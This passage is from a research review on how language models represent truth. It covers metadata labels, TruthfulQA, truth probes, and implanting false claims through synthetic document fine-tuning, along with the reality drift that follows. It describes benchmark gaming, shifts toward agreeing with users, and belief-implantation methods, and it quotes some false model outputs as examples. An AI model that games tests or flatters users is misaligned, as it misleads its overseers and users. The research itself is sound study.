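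The paper offers two possible explanations and doesn't choose between them. The model may learn which groups of documents are worth more attention, or the labels may help it organise what it learns.

### Which labels help

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared three labels: the full web address, a score for educational quality, and a pair of topic and format labels from the classifiers of Wettig and colleagues. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, leaving the label blank for a random 10% of the text instead of adding a cooldown. These are the averages over nine tests, with no labels in the test prompts:

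| Label during training | No examples in prompt (%) | Five examples in prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Web address and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 |

Only the address helped, and only when the prompt contained examples. With five examples, the model trained with addresses reached the ordinary model's final score after 60 billion tokens. The team also tried the cooldown method, which scored 46.7%, no better than ordinary training. They suggest that differences in data, models and test software could explain why they didn't reproduce the earlier gain.

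Topic and format labels were more useful for steering. To strengthen a label's effect, Fan and colleagues computed the model's scores for each possible next token with and without the label, and exaggerated the difference:

$$s = s_{\text{no label}} + \gamma\,(s_{\text{label}} - s_{\text{no label}}).$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ is the same as adding the label, and higher values strengthen the label's effect. The experiment used $\gamma = 1.5$ on 50 unfinished sentences about health, and GPT-4o rated the continuations out of 10. The label "Health, Knowledge Article" raised the average from 8.01 to 9.07, while the address of a medical news site raised it from 8.19 to 8.70. The same topic and format label did not improve the average for a model trained without labels (7.75 before, 7.66 after). The ratings combined correctness with coherence and relevance, so they do not measure accuracy alone.

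*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up six months later, revised the conclusion that only web addresses speed up training. It replaced the three-level quality score with a two-digit one, and the fixed list of topics and formats with open-ended descriptions. With these changes, both kinds of label sped up training. The model trained with the finer quality score matched the ordinary model's final score after 60 billion tokens, and the one trained with the finer descriptions did so after 80 billion. Combining the address with the finer quality score helped early on, but the final result was about the same as with no labels.

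One possible reason coarse labels are useless is that an ideal predictor loses very little by inferring a broad genre itself. With 576 combinations of topic and format, a label can reduce its loss by at most $\ln 576 \approx 6.4$ nats per document on average, or about 0.006 nats per token for a 1,000-token document. If ordinary models come close to this ideal, that would explain the results, but other explanations would fit too.

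Fan and colleagues tested finer distinctions by using a small classifier to predict three properties from a model's internal state after at most 100 tokens: the topic, the quality level, and which of 13 *Guardian* writers had written an article. The classifier did worst on all three with the model trained without labels. Ordinary training evidently produces a less clear representation of some information about sources and style, at least in models of this size.

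Developers have since used labels in much larger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a 196-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company StepFun. Each training document began with labels for its content type (such as book, paper or web page), language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model was also trained to predict the labels. After that, the labels stayed in the text but no longer counted towards the loss. This shows that labelling is practical at scale, but not how much it helps, because StepFun gives no comparison with an unlabelled version.

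### The cost on short prompts

A model that always receives a label gets less practice at inferring it from the text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* with artificial text whose hidden type they controlled. They generated the text with context-free grammars, which build a sequence by repeatedly replacing symbols with strings of other symbols. Each sequence went through five rounds of replacement, and each round used one of two sets of rules, giving 32 possible grammars. A full label listed the set used in each round.

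The team trained small transformers with labels that revealed none, one, three or five of the choices. Half of the labelled models' training sequences had the label blanked out. They then gave each model the start of an unlabelled sequence and measured how often it completed the sequence grammatically:

| Choices revealed in training | 5-token prompt (%) | 10-token prompt (%) | 25-token prompt (%) | 50-token prompt (%) |
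|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| 1 | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

With a five-token prompt, the models trained on detailed labels failed almost completely. With longer prompts, the models trained on one or three choices did slightly better than the unlabelled model, while the fully labelled model roughly matched it. Classifiers applied to the models' internal states showed a similar pattern. After five tokens, they identified the grammar at about chance level in the models trained with three or five choices, but most of the gap had closed by 50 to 100 tokens.

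Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the two factors of the mixture formula, using the label in place of the genre. The model has to infer the label from the prompt, then predict the text given that label. Training with labels makes the prediction easier to learn but gives the model less training in inferring the label. The model therefore does better on long prompts, where the label is easy to infer, than on short ones, where poor inference of the label makes the text that follows worse.

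One of the paper's measurements fits this explanation poorly. The average next-token loss on unlabelled text was almost identical for all the models, even at the fifth token, where a model that had failed to infer the grammar should have had a higher loss. Small errors that build up over a generated sequence might explain why the two results differ.

The pattern matches the tests on real text, where web addresses helped when the prompt contained five examples but not when it contained none. It also means the better internal representations in *Beyond URLs*, measured after up to 100 tokens, do not contradict the grammar study. A cooldown may reduce the problem, because the model has to infer the source of every document in this final period of training.

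### Labels and junk data

The largest reported benefit of a label comes from an earlier experiment on memory for facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and estimated how many bits of biographical information each model stored per parameter. The models stored about 1 bit per parameter when the training data contained no junk text and each fact appeared 100 times in different wordings.

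The useful biographies then made up only one eighth of the training text. The rest was "junk", biographies drawn from 100 million other invented people, so many that most facts about them hardly ever recurred. In some runs, a special token marked the start of every useful biography.

| Training text | Times each useful fact appeared | Storage of useful facts, compared with no junk at 100 appearances |
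|---|---|---|
| Useful and junk | 100 | 20 times lower |
| Useful and junk | 300 | 3 times lower |
| Useful and junk | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
| Useful (marked) and junk | 100 | 2 times lower |
| Useful (marked) and junk | 300 | The same |
| Useful and highly repetitive text | 100 | The same |

The token itself didn't indicate that the text was valuable, and marking the junk instead also worked. Marking documents probably helps because storing a fact lowers the loss only if the fact comes up again, and the token lets the model distinguish which documents contain such facts.

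Allen-Zhu and Li suggested adding domain names to all pretraining documents, and the 2025 experiments with web addresses tested this on real text. The gains were far smaller than the tenfold recovery in the table. The experiments measured test scores rather than stored facts, and the facts on real websites do not divide neatly into those that recur and those that never do, so the synthetic figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect on the web.

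### Source and truth

The same procedure generated both the useful and the junk biographies, and all of them were fictional. The only difference was that the useful ones were repeated. A website that restated one conspiracy theory in a thousand wordings would also count as useful by this standard.

A source label can still help a model choose the right fact when the answer depends on the source. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, give the example of the school year, which starts in September in the United States but not in Australia. They trained models on news articles with and without labels giving the address, country and continent, then asked 1,700 questions under two different country labels. A model succeeded on a question if it favoured the locally correct answer both times. Training with labels raised the success rate from 6.0% to 7.8% for models with 1 billion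 parameters, and from 21.4% to 24.1% for models with 3 billion. Both models in each comparison received the country labels at test time, so the difference came from training. Model size mattered much more than labels, and labels could not make up for leaving a continent out of the training data.

The same mechanism can also produce false statements. With the label "Fashion & Beauty, Personal Blog" and a high $\gamma$, a model from Fan and colleagues wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup". With no label, it wrote that he was trying to become king. Labels from respectable sources can produce errors too. When steered by the address of the medical news site, another of their models wrote that Paris is known for the discovery of insulin, which happened in Toronto, and of the X-ray, which happened in Würzburg. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger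 one would get more of the facts right, but the training objective does not tie the label to accuracy.

These experiments barely address stance. Although a domain name can distinguish a satirical site from a newspaper, it can't distinguish a joke from a sincere post on the same forum. Explicitly labeling a document as false is a different intervention, and it doesn't always work. Gao and colleagues did not study how their method interacts with post-training, so it is also unknown how much of the benefit remains in a finished assistant.

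## Why the truth of a continuation depends on its context

A language model can write a false sentence even though its parameters hold the correct fact. Three things need separating:

- **Storage:** the associations that training has left in the parameters, such as France with Paris.
- **Likelihood in this document:** the probability the model gives each continuation after reading the prompt.
- **Output:** the tokens that sampling actually picks.

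A large model has probably learned both that breaking a mirror only makes a mess and that, according to superstition, it brings seven years of bad luck. The model is more likely to continue a physics worksheet with the mess and a folk tale with the bad luck. When a model writes that a broken mirror brings bad luck, a reader can't tell from that sentence alone whether the model lacks the fact, correctly inferred the document's genre, or sampled an unlikely token.

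### Imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high likelihood on the model's training distribution. GPT-3's answer that coughing can help stop a heart attack is an example. People write this, so a better predictor might repeat it more often. In contrast, GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (it is 152643) because it had failed to learn multiplication, and a better predictor would make that mistake less often.

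To measure this, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. They tested the first batch on the largest GPT-3 and discarded the questions it consistently got right, leaving 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false about the real world, so "No comment" counts.

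The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Its answers were both true and informative on 21% of the questions, compared with 87% for the human. Changing the prompt had a large effect on GPT-3's truthfulness but not on its share of true and informative answers, so the truthful answers gained with the encouraging prompt must mostly have been evasions.

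Larger models generally did worse on TruthfulQA in 2021. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. For a question about what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 generated "You smash a mirror", while the largest generated an answer about seven years of bad luck. GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend even though its answers were not used to select the questions, so the trend was not just a result of removing questions that the largest GPT-3 could answer. Larger models did better when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, so the form of the questions did not explain the trend either.

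Some of the false answers came from fiction. GPT-3 said that all artificial intelligences currently follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his stories. When asked for a reasonable defence against a suspected vampire "in real life", it advised inviting them in and staking them. Both questions contained a cue that they were about reality, but the association with stories was stronger.

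The trend with size has since ended. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, report that the most capable models now often score highest, and that even base models seem to improve with scale. The strongest model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored close to the human level. Base models still score well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training adds a tendency to answer truthfully, in addition to any knowledge it adds.

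*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the benchmark's original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Evans and colleagues replaced that version with one that offers one correct and one incorrect answer per question, but they found that models scored similarly on both versions and concluded that the older results were probably valid.

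In the new version, too, surface features of the answers help reveal which ones are correct. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a classifier on six such features, including length, hedging and the number of negations. It picked out correct answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions, and negation was the most predictive feature. Some of the link between negation and correctness is legitimate, because the right reply to a misconception is often "no". But a model could raise its score just by learning to contradict the question. Removing the most revealing pairs left 476 of 790 and cut the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%.

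### The truthful persona

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models can do better than repeat what people write most often, because truthful authors resemble one another. The BBC and the *New York Times*, for example, agree on many facts and share a formal style. A model could group such authors into one truthful persona, infer from a prompt that one of them wrote it, and predict an accurate continuation even on a subject where it has never seen that author. According to this hypothesis, the inference is possible only if truthful authors share recognisable features.

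The first test used Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model that gave more untruthful answers than truthful ones to the TruthfulQA questions. Joshi and colleagues trained probes, which are classifiers that take a model's internal state as input, to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful before it began writing. The best probe scored about 65% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The score rose as Alpaca processed more of the question, while a probe applied to the fixed instruction before the question did no better than guessing.

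This is only modest evidence for a persona, because a probe that detected how hard a question is would also predict false answers. The probe did better than guessing in five of the six largest categories, so topic can't be the whole explanation, but difficulty within a topic could be. Joshi and colleagues suspect that the probe detects the question's style or a false assumption in the question.

They then fine-tuned Alpaca on 80% of the questions, with either true or false answers, and tested it on the rest. No fact in the training questions helped with the test questions. They also tested it on 83 questions from a separate collection of misconceptions, and ran two control experiments with ordinary question-answering data.

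| Fine-tuning data | Truthful on unseen TruthfulQA questions (%) | Truthful on other misconceptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 54.2 |
| TruthfulQA, true answers | 74.4 | 59.4 |
| TruthfulQA, false answers | 9.8 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 49.2 |

An automatic judge scored the first column and people scored the second. The gain also appeared on whole categories held out of training, and fine-tuning on a fifth of the data worked as well as using four fifths. We would expect these results if fine-tuning only has to select an existing persona.

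Learning to say "no" could explain part of the jump from 39% to 74%. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this, and the later audit by Namjoo and colleagues makes it more plausible. The second column is a better test. It shows a gain of only 5 points after training on true answers, and each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. The fall after training on false answers was much larger than that margin. The experiment is therefore fairly clear evidence that untruthfulness transfers to other questions, but weaker evidence that truthfulness does.

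To test the role of the data's structure, Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on equations attributed to several artificial authors. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, one symbol might truly mean addition, so that 3 and 2 give 5, while some authors used it for subtraction and got 1. In one version of the data, some authors were truthful about nearly every operator and others about almost none. In the other, each author was right about some operators and wrong about others, with no common pattern. Both versions contained true equations for every operator.

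The researchers then asked the model to complete equations that paired an author with an operator it had never seen that author use. When the training data included authors who were consistently truthful or consistently untruthful, the model answered correctly for the truthful authors and incorrectly for the untruthful ones. Without such authors, it gave the false answer even for the most truthful author, because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about that operator. To extend an author's truthfulness to a new operator, the model needed a pattern in who made true statements as well as the statements themselves.

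A final measurement supports the distinction between what a model stores and what it outputs. Just before the model wrote its answer, one probe could recover the true answer with 92–100% accuracy and another the false one with 79–96% accuracy, regardless of the kind of author. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached only 24–48%. The model had apparently computed both answers and then used the author to choose between them. However, each equation began with a token naming its author, whereas a real model would have to infer the author from the text.

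### How a truth direction can form

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can learn to separate true from false statements without stylistic cues. The researchers hypothesize that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that detects a false statement can then predict the next statement better by giving the correct answer a lower probability.

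Their training examples have four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, where $x$ and $x'$ are subjects and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes. An example might be "France's capital", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the generator draws both at random. With many possible attributes, a model that tracks whether the first pair was true lowers its loss on $y'$ by

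$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log \rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho).$$

This reduction in loss is largest, at 0.69 nats, when half the examples are true. When 99% are true, it is only 0.056 nats, so the incentive is weak but still present.

**The mechanism.** The simplest version of the model has one attention layer that averages over the tokens read so far. A matrix $W$ transforms each token's vector before the averaging, and a normalisation step then rescales the result to a fixed length. Write $e$ for the vector that represents a token as input, $u$ for the vector that raises a token's probability as output, and $g(x)$ for the correct attribute of $x$. Training produces a matrix that behaves as follows, with all four coefficients positive:

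$$W e_x = \beta_1 u_{g(x)} - \alpha_1 e_x, \qquad W e_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y.$$

The subject "France" adds Paris and subtracts France, and the attribute "Paris" adds France and subtracts Paris, so their contributions cancel when the two appear together. After "France, Rome", the model has added Paris and Italy and subtracted France and Rome, so four terms remain. If every coefficient is 1, the sum has length 0 for the true pair and 2 for the false one.

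Normalisation turns this difference in length into a difference in confidence. Suppose the model's vector also contains a component of length 1 for the next answer, "British". After the true pair, this is the only component, so it keeps its full length. After the false pair, the vector's total length is $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.24$, so rescaling shrinks the "British" component to about 0.45. The leftover Paris component also competes with "British", and in the trained model the two get equal scores.

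The rescaling also creates a truth direction, a direction in the space of internal states along which true statements lie further than false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in this model, no straight boundary separates true from false pairs before the rescaling, but one does afterwards.

The team also trained a one-layer model in which every part could change, with 512 subjects and 99% true examples. It learned in two phases. In the first, it memorised the facts within 1,000 batches and predicted the correct attribute with near certainty even in false sequences. In the second, the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and at about the same time the model began to lower its confidence after a false pair. This order makes sense because the model cannot detect a mismatch until it has stored the correct pairs. Raising the share of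 true examples to 99.9% delayed the second phase but did not prevent it. With no false examples, the direction never appeared in the fully trainable model.

Small transformers went through the same two phases when trained on pairs of factual claims that were either both true or both false. Ravfogel and colleagues then tested Llama 3 8B, an ordinarily pretrained model, on sentences about which languages people speak. The correct answer to the next sentence was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Pushing the model's internal state along its truth direction raised the probability of the correct answer again, even after false sentences. These results fit the hypothesis but do not show that Llama uses the cancellation mechanism, and Ravfogel and colleagues consider that unlikely.

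The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker than it first appears. It comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were labelled certainly false, and two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened. In "The bridge did not collapse", the collapse is labelled false, although the sentence may be true. The figures therefore show that denials cluster in news articles, which does not establish the hypothesis that errors cluster.

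### A reliable source and an unreliable one

Few real sources are always right or wrong at random. Suppose that, before we read a document, it is equally likely to have come from a reliable source, whose claims are true 95% of the time, or an unreliable one, whose claims are true 40% of the time. The mixture formula, applied to sources instead of genres, gives the probability that the next claim is true.

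| Claims so far | Weight on the reliable source | Chance that the next claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 67.5% |
| 1 true | 70% | 79% |
| 3 true | 93% | 91% |
| 3 true, then 1 false | 53% | 69% |
| 1 false | 8% | 44% |
| 3 false | 0.06% | 40% |

After three true claims, for example, the reliable source has a likelihood of $0.95^3 \approx 0.857$ and the unreliable one $0.4^3 = 0.064$. This puts 93% of the weight on the reliable source, so the probability that the next claim is true is $0.93 \times 0.95 + 0.07 \times 0.4 \approx 0.91$. A single false claim reverses almost all of this shift, because the reliable source makes so few errors that even one is strong evidence against it.

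The predictor also has to distinguish true claims from false ones. If the first three claims are about a village that its training data doesn't cover, and nothing else in the text indicates the source, its estimate stays at 67.5%. A model with more stored facts can therefore be more sensitive to errors in its context.

A novel set in Lisbon may have accurate street names but invented residents. After three correct street names, the two-source predictor would assign a high probability to the next claim being true, even if it was about the heroine's brother. This error arises because the predictor gives each source a single level of reliability. Suppose instead that travel guides and novels are both right about streets 95% of the time, but that travel guides are right about residents 95% of the time and novels almost never. Correct street names then provide no evidence about which kind of book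 it is, and the predictor has to rely on other cues, such as dialogue or a character's thoughts.

An experiment on lists of claims suggests that models respond to context more flexibly than by lowering their trust in everything. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, gave 21 models a list of 100 statements and then asked whether a true statement was correct. Some lists described places from well-known fiction, such as Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Others described cities with made-up names that the models were unlikely to have met in training. The made-up names generally led models to withdraw more of the true statements they had previously accepted, often more than half. Familiar fiction may have had less effect because the models had learned where its claims apply. But a bare list is very different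 from a novel, where the plot shows that the people are invented.

A Victorian physicist who wrote that light travels through the luminiferous aether was careful, formal and right about many other things. By the logic of the truthful persona, such a document looks trustworthy, and a good predictor should continue it with more about the aether. The best continuation is then false, even though an honest expert of the time would have endorsed it and its style suggests a reliable source.

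Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, examined what happens inside a model in such cases. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five general types from past eras. They then used a truth probe to compare falsehoods the character would have believed with falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. The average false statement scores 0 on their scale, and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning the model on 300 in-character answers raised the score of the believed falsehoods by only 0.05. When challenged, the fine-tuned model defended them just 14% of the time, often retracting the claim while staying in character.

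The character still had some effect, since falsehoods it would believe consistently scored higher than those it would reject. But the direction learned by a probe trained to tell these two groups apart was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, so Llama seems to represent what a character would endorse separately from what is true. Llama 3.3 70B is an assistant, though, and a base model reading 50 pages of Victorian physics, with no instruction to play a character, might behave differently.

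### Truth, consensus or the speaker

Researchers usually find a truth direction by training a probe on statements labelled true or false, and the probe will use any feature that separates the two groups, including features unrelated to truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, these probes got negated sentences almost perfectly backwards. One direction worked for both affirmative and negated sentences only in the middle layers, so an early-layer probe may mostly detect whether a sentence is affirmative. Truth became readable much later in the network for arithmetic than for simple facts.

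The speaker's reliability is a more serious alternative explanation. Sturgeon and colleagues found little sign that the truth direction follows the speaker, but in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found cases where it seems to. They replayed conversations in which a chatbot came to describe itself as conscious, or as a god, and measured how Gemma 3 27B represented "yes" and "no" answers to various questions. Answers about basic science stayed roughly where they were, but for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?", the two answers swapped places along the truth direction. A story clearly labelled as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

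The two results may be compatible. If the conversation sets up a conscious character, then "you" arguably refers to that character, and "yes" is the right answer within the role-play. A claim about the aether contains no word like "you", so changing the speaker doesn't change what it refers to. But some of the shifts have no such justification. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that even irrelevant context can noticeably move a sentence along the truth direction.

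Probes also respond to correctness within a fictional world. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on facts about the real world also worked on statements such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", and that probes trained on such statements worked on real-world facts. The same probes did little better than chance when a model changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the cases together worked on all of them, so a general truth direction exists. But pushing the model along that direction slightly reduced its accuracy, while pushing it along directions specific to one kind of truth improved it. The model may therefore make little use of the general direction when choosing an answer.

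A single line from false to true may also be too simple a description of how models represent truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) examined 16 models and found a third signal for statements that are neither true nor false. It also found that the models do not represent falsehood as simply the reverse of truth.

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that truth probes detect consensus. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that they capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts. In the one-layer model, consensus and truth are identical by definition, because the "true" attribute is the one most often paired with the subject in training. The historical falsehoods, such as the existence of the aether, do not separate the two either, because hardly anyone believes them now.

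A model that had learned a truthful persona could in principle do better than a majority vote. When the context suggested a careful author, it could favour a minority's correction of a popular myth. But it would still follow the consensus of reliable authors, and would be wrong wherever they were all wrong.

Testing this requires claims that most documents get wrong and careful ones get right. TruthfulQA contains such claims, but its true and false answers also tend to differ in style. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on nine models' internal representations of its answers, then tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the style of a true one. The classifier for Llama 3.2 3B was right 27% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Training it on the cleaned set of 476 pairs raised this to 45%, and five of the nine classifiers improved significantly.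 Classifiers trained on the full benchmark therefore learn, at least in part, how corrections are worded, so it remains unclear whether the models represent those corrections as true.

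## Whether models keep fiction apart from what they take to be true

A model that reads a chapter about a boy at a school for wizards can infer from the chapter that the events are invented. If a user asks whether Harry Potter exists, the model has no chapter to go by and must rely on what it learned in training. Even a model that easily recognises a made-up document in a prompt may repeat the document's claims as fact after being trained on it.

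### Fictional, real and unfamiliar

Early chatbots were unreliable even at judging whether statements in a prompt were true. In *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, Khatun and Brown (2024) asked nine models about 885 statements, including conspiracy theories and fiction, in several wordings such as "Is this true?" and "Is this true in the real world?" Only two answered fairly consistently. Four of the nine also wrote stories in which a given statement was true. For the statement that unicorns exist, the stories began in a world without unicorns, until somebody found one in a jungle. None was set in a world where unicorns had always been normal. All nine models date from 2023 or earlier, so these results are mostly of historical interest.

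A model can also fail to recognise a name, which is different from knowing that the name is fictional. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares how Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, completes sentences about the heights of real and invented mountains. Phi-2 gave 3,724 metres for Mount Cook and about 2,800 for the invented Mount Silverhorn, with almost equal confidence. Inside the network, Mount Cook was associated with words such as "volcano" and "climbers", while Silverhorn was associated only with generic numbers. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes an internal feature in another model that activates on names the model does not recognise.

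Signals like these can't explain how a model identifies Harry Potter as fictional, because the model has stored a lot of information about him. Similarly, Dies and colleagues put well-known fiction in a separate category because a model may recognise its claims even though they are neither true nor false of the real world.

### Implanting a claim with synthetic documents

Researchers can study what training stores by training a model on a claim they made up. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they describe a world in which the claim is true, have a language model write thousands of documents set in that world, and train on those documents with the same loss as in pretraining. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used this method to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in the assistant version of Llama 3.3 70B. Each run used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens,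 including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document began with a short tag that was excluded from the loss. Without the tag and the web pages, the models tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

The researchers then measured how deeply the model believed the claim. "Belief" is shorthand for acting as if a claim is true across varied questions, and implies nothing about inner experience. They looked at three properties, illustrated here with the false claim that cakes are usually baked at 450°F rather than 350°F:

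- **Generality:** whether the model uses the claim in tasks that do not mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness:** whether the claim survives when a user tells the model that it was trained on something false, or when a second model argues against it for four turns.
- **Internal representation:** whether a truth probe classifies the claim as true.

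Most of the implanted claims did well on all three. Giving models more time to reason made little difference, and they rarely changed position while reasoning. The exceptions were mainly what Slocum and colleagues call egregious claims, which contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but could point out the error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability the original model gave to a false claim predicted fairly well how successfully training would implant it ($r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures).

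A stricter probe, trained to tell implanted falsehoods from truths, detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. It relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so models may store some implanted claims a little like hypotheticals. However, the probe may also have responded to the synthetic documents' frequent use of words expressing surprise.

### Labelling the documents as false

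The experiments with web addresses showed that source labels affect what a model learns, so labelling a document as false might stop the model from believing it. Slocum and colleagues tested several such labels. One described the document as synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the claim and identified the errors. A third used the phrase "a fake document from Makebelievistan".

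When asked whether documents with disclaimers were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the disclaimers and recognised that the contents were false. Training on the documents still implanted the claims. The disclaimers weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones.

The training loss may explain this. Storing the claim that Roman concrete absorbs methane helps the model predict the rest of a document that makes the claim, whether or not the document opens with a disclaimer. The model could learn to assert the claim only after a disclaimer, but training barely rewards that restriction because hardly any other documents in the training set mention Roman concrete.

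A label did work when Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats instead of documents, with a hidden instruction that listed the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer expressed belief in those facts. Both the chat format and the instruction to pretend seem to matter, since a plain disclaimer in a chat affected only egregious claims, and an instruction to pretend at the top of a document reduced belief without reliably preventing it.

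Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed a role-playing part of the model but not the model's normal truthful behaviour. Another possible explanation, which is simpler, is that an assistant can already produce such replies by following the instruction, so its loss starts low and training has little to change.

*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) shows that a model can store a claim together with the fact that it is fictional. Penman trained a set of small networks to adjust the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the model's parameters. The aim was for the resulting model to answer like one that had been told the material was fictional. The networks then worked on new, unlabeled documents. The table gives the share of answers in which Alibaba's Qwen3-8B treated the implanted material as false.

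| Training | Ed Sheeran won Olympic gold in the 100 metres (%) | An invented dentist (%) | 24 invented novelists (%) | 50 other invented entities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without labels | 22 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Documents labelled as false | 22 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Documents without labels, gradient altered | 94 | 76 | 89 | 94 |

With the altered gradient, the models could still report the details of the invented material, but described it as fictional. Labels in the text made no consistent difference. Penman tested only one 8-billion-parameter model, and preparing the technique took about 190 GPU-hours for each kind of label.

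### Reality drift

Training on invented material can also affect things the documents never mention. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, tested this with prompts such as "Is Harry Potter real or fictional? It is". They compared the probabilities of the two possible next words,

$$p = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})},$$

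and averaged the result over several wordings and system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's words).

They trained assistant models on documents describing one of four unusual behaviours, such as a preoccupation with animal welfare. These documents also mentioned invented companies, people and AI models as if they existed. Here are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Measure | Original assistant | Assistant trained on the documents | Grafted assistant |
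|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Harry Potter is real | 1% | 55% | 25% |
| Chance that the Tyrell Corporation (from *Blade Runner*) is real | 3% | 53% | 18% |
| Chance that the invented entities in the documents are real | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| Gap between real and famous fictional entities (points) | 85 | 39 | 63 |
| Gap between real entities and newly made-up ones (points) | 87 | 31 | 70 |

The documents were supposed to raise only the third row. Nutter and colleagues call the rest of the change reality drift.

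The drift may look worse than it is, because the test forces a choice between two words. Going from 1% to 55% multiplies the odds of "real" by about 120. Suppose training had only made the word "real" 120 times more likely relative to "fictional" after every such question. A real entity at 95% would then rise to 99.96%, and the gap between real and fictional entities would shrink sharply, even though the model could still rank real things above fictional ones.

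Internal measurements help separate these possibilities. Nutter and colleagues tested how well truth probes trained on the original model ranked statements that real entities exist above the same statements about fictional ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For Qwen3-14B, the score fell from 84 to 65, so the model's internal distinction between real and fictional entities had weakened. For Llama 3.3 70B, the score fell only from 84 to 82, although the gap in the word test dropped from 87 points to 50. Much of Llama's drift may therefore be a change in how it answers, with its internal distinction mostly intact.

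**Grafting.** The last column shows a way to reduce the drift. Nutter and colleagues trained the base model on the documents, recorded how its parameters changed, and added the same change to the finished assistant:

$$\theta_{\text{grafted}} = \theta_{\text{assistant}} + (\theta_{\text{base, trained}} - \theta_{\text{base}}),$$

where each $\theta$ is a full set of parameters. The grafted assistant believed in the invented entities just as strongly, with much less drift. It often showed the intended behaviour less, though. On a 100-point scale, it scored 7 points lower than the directly trained assistant for Qwen and 32 points lower for Llama.

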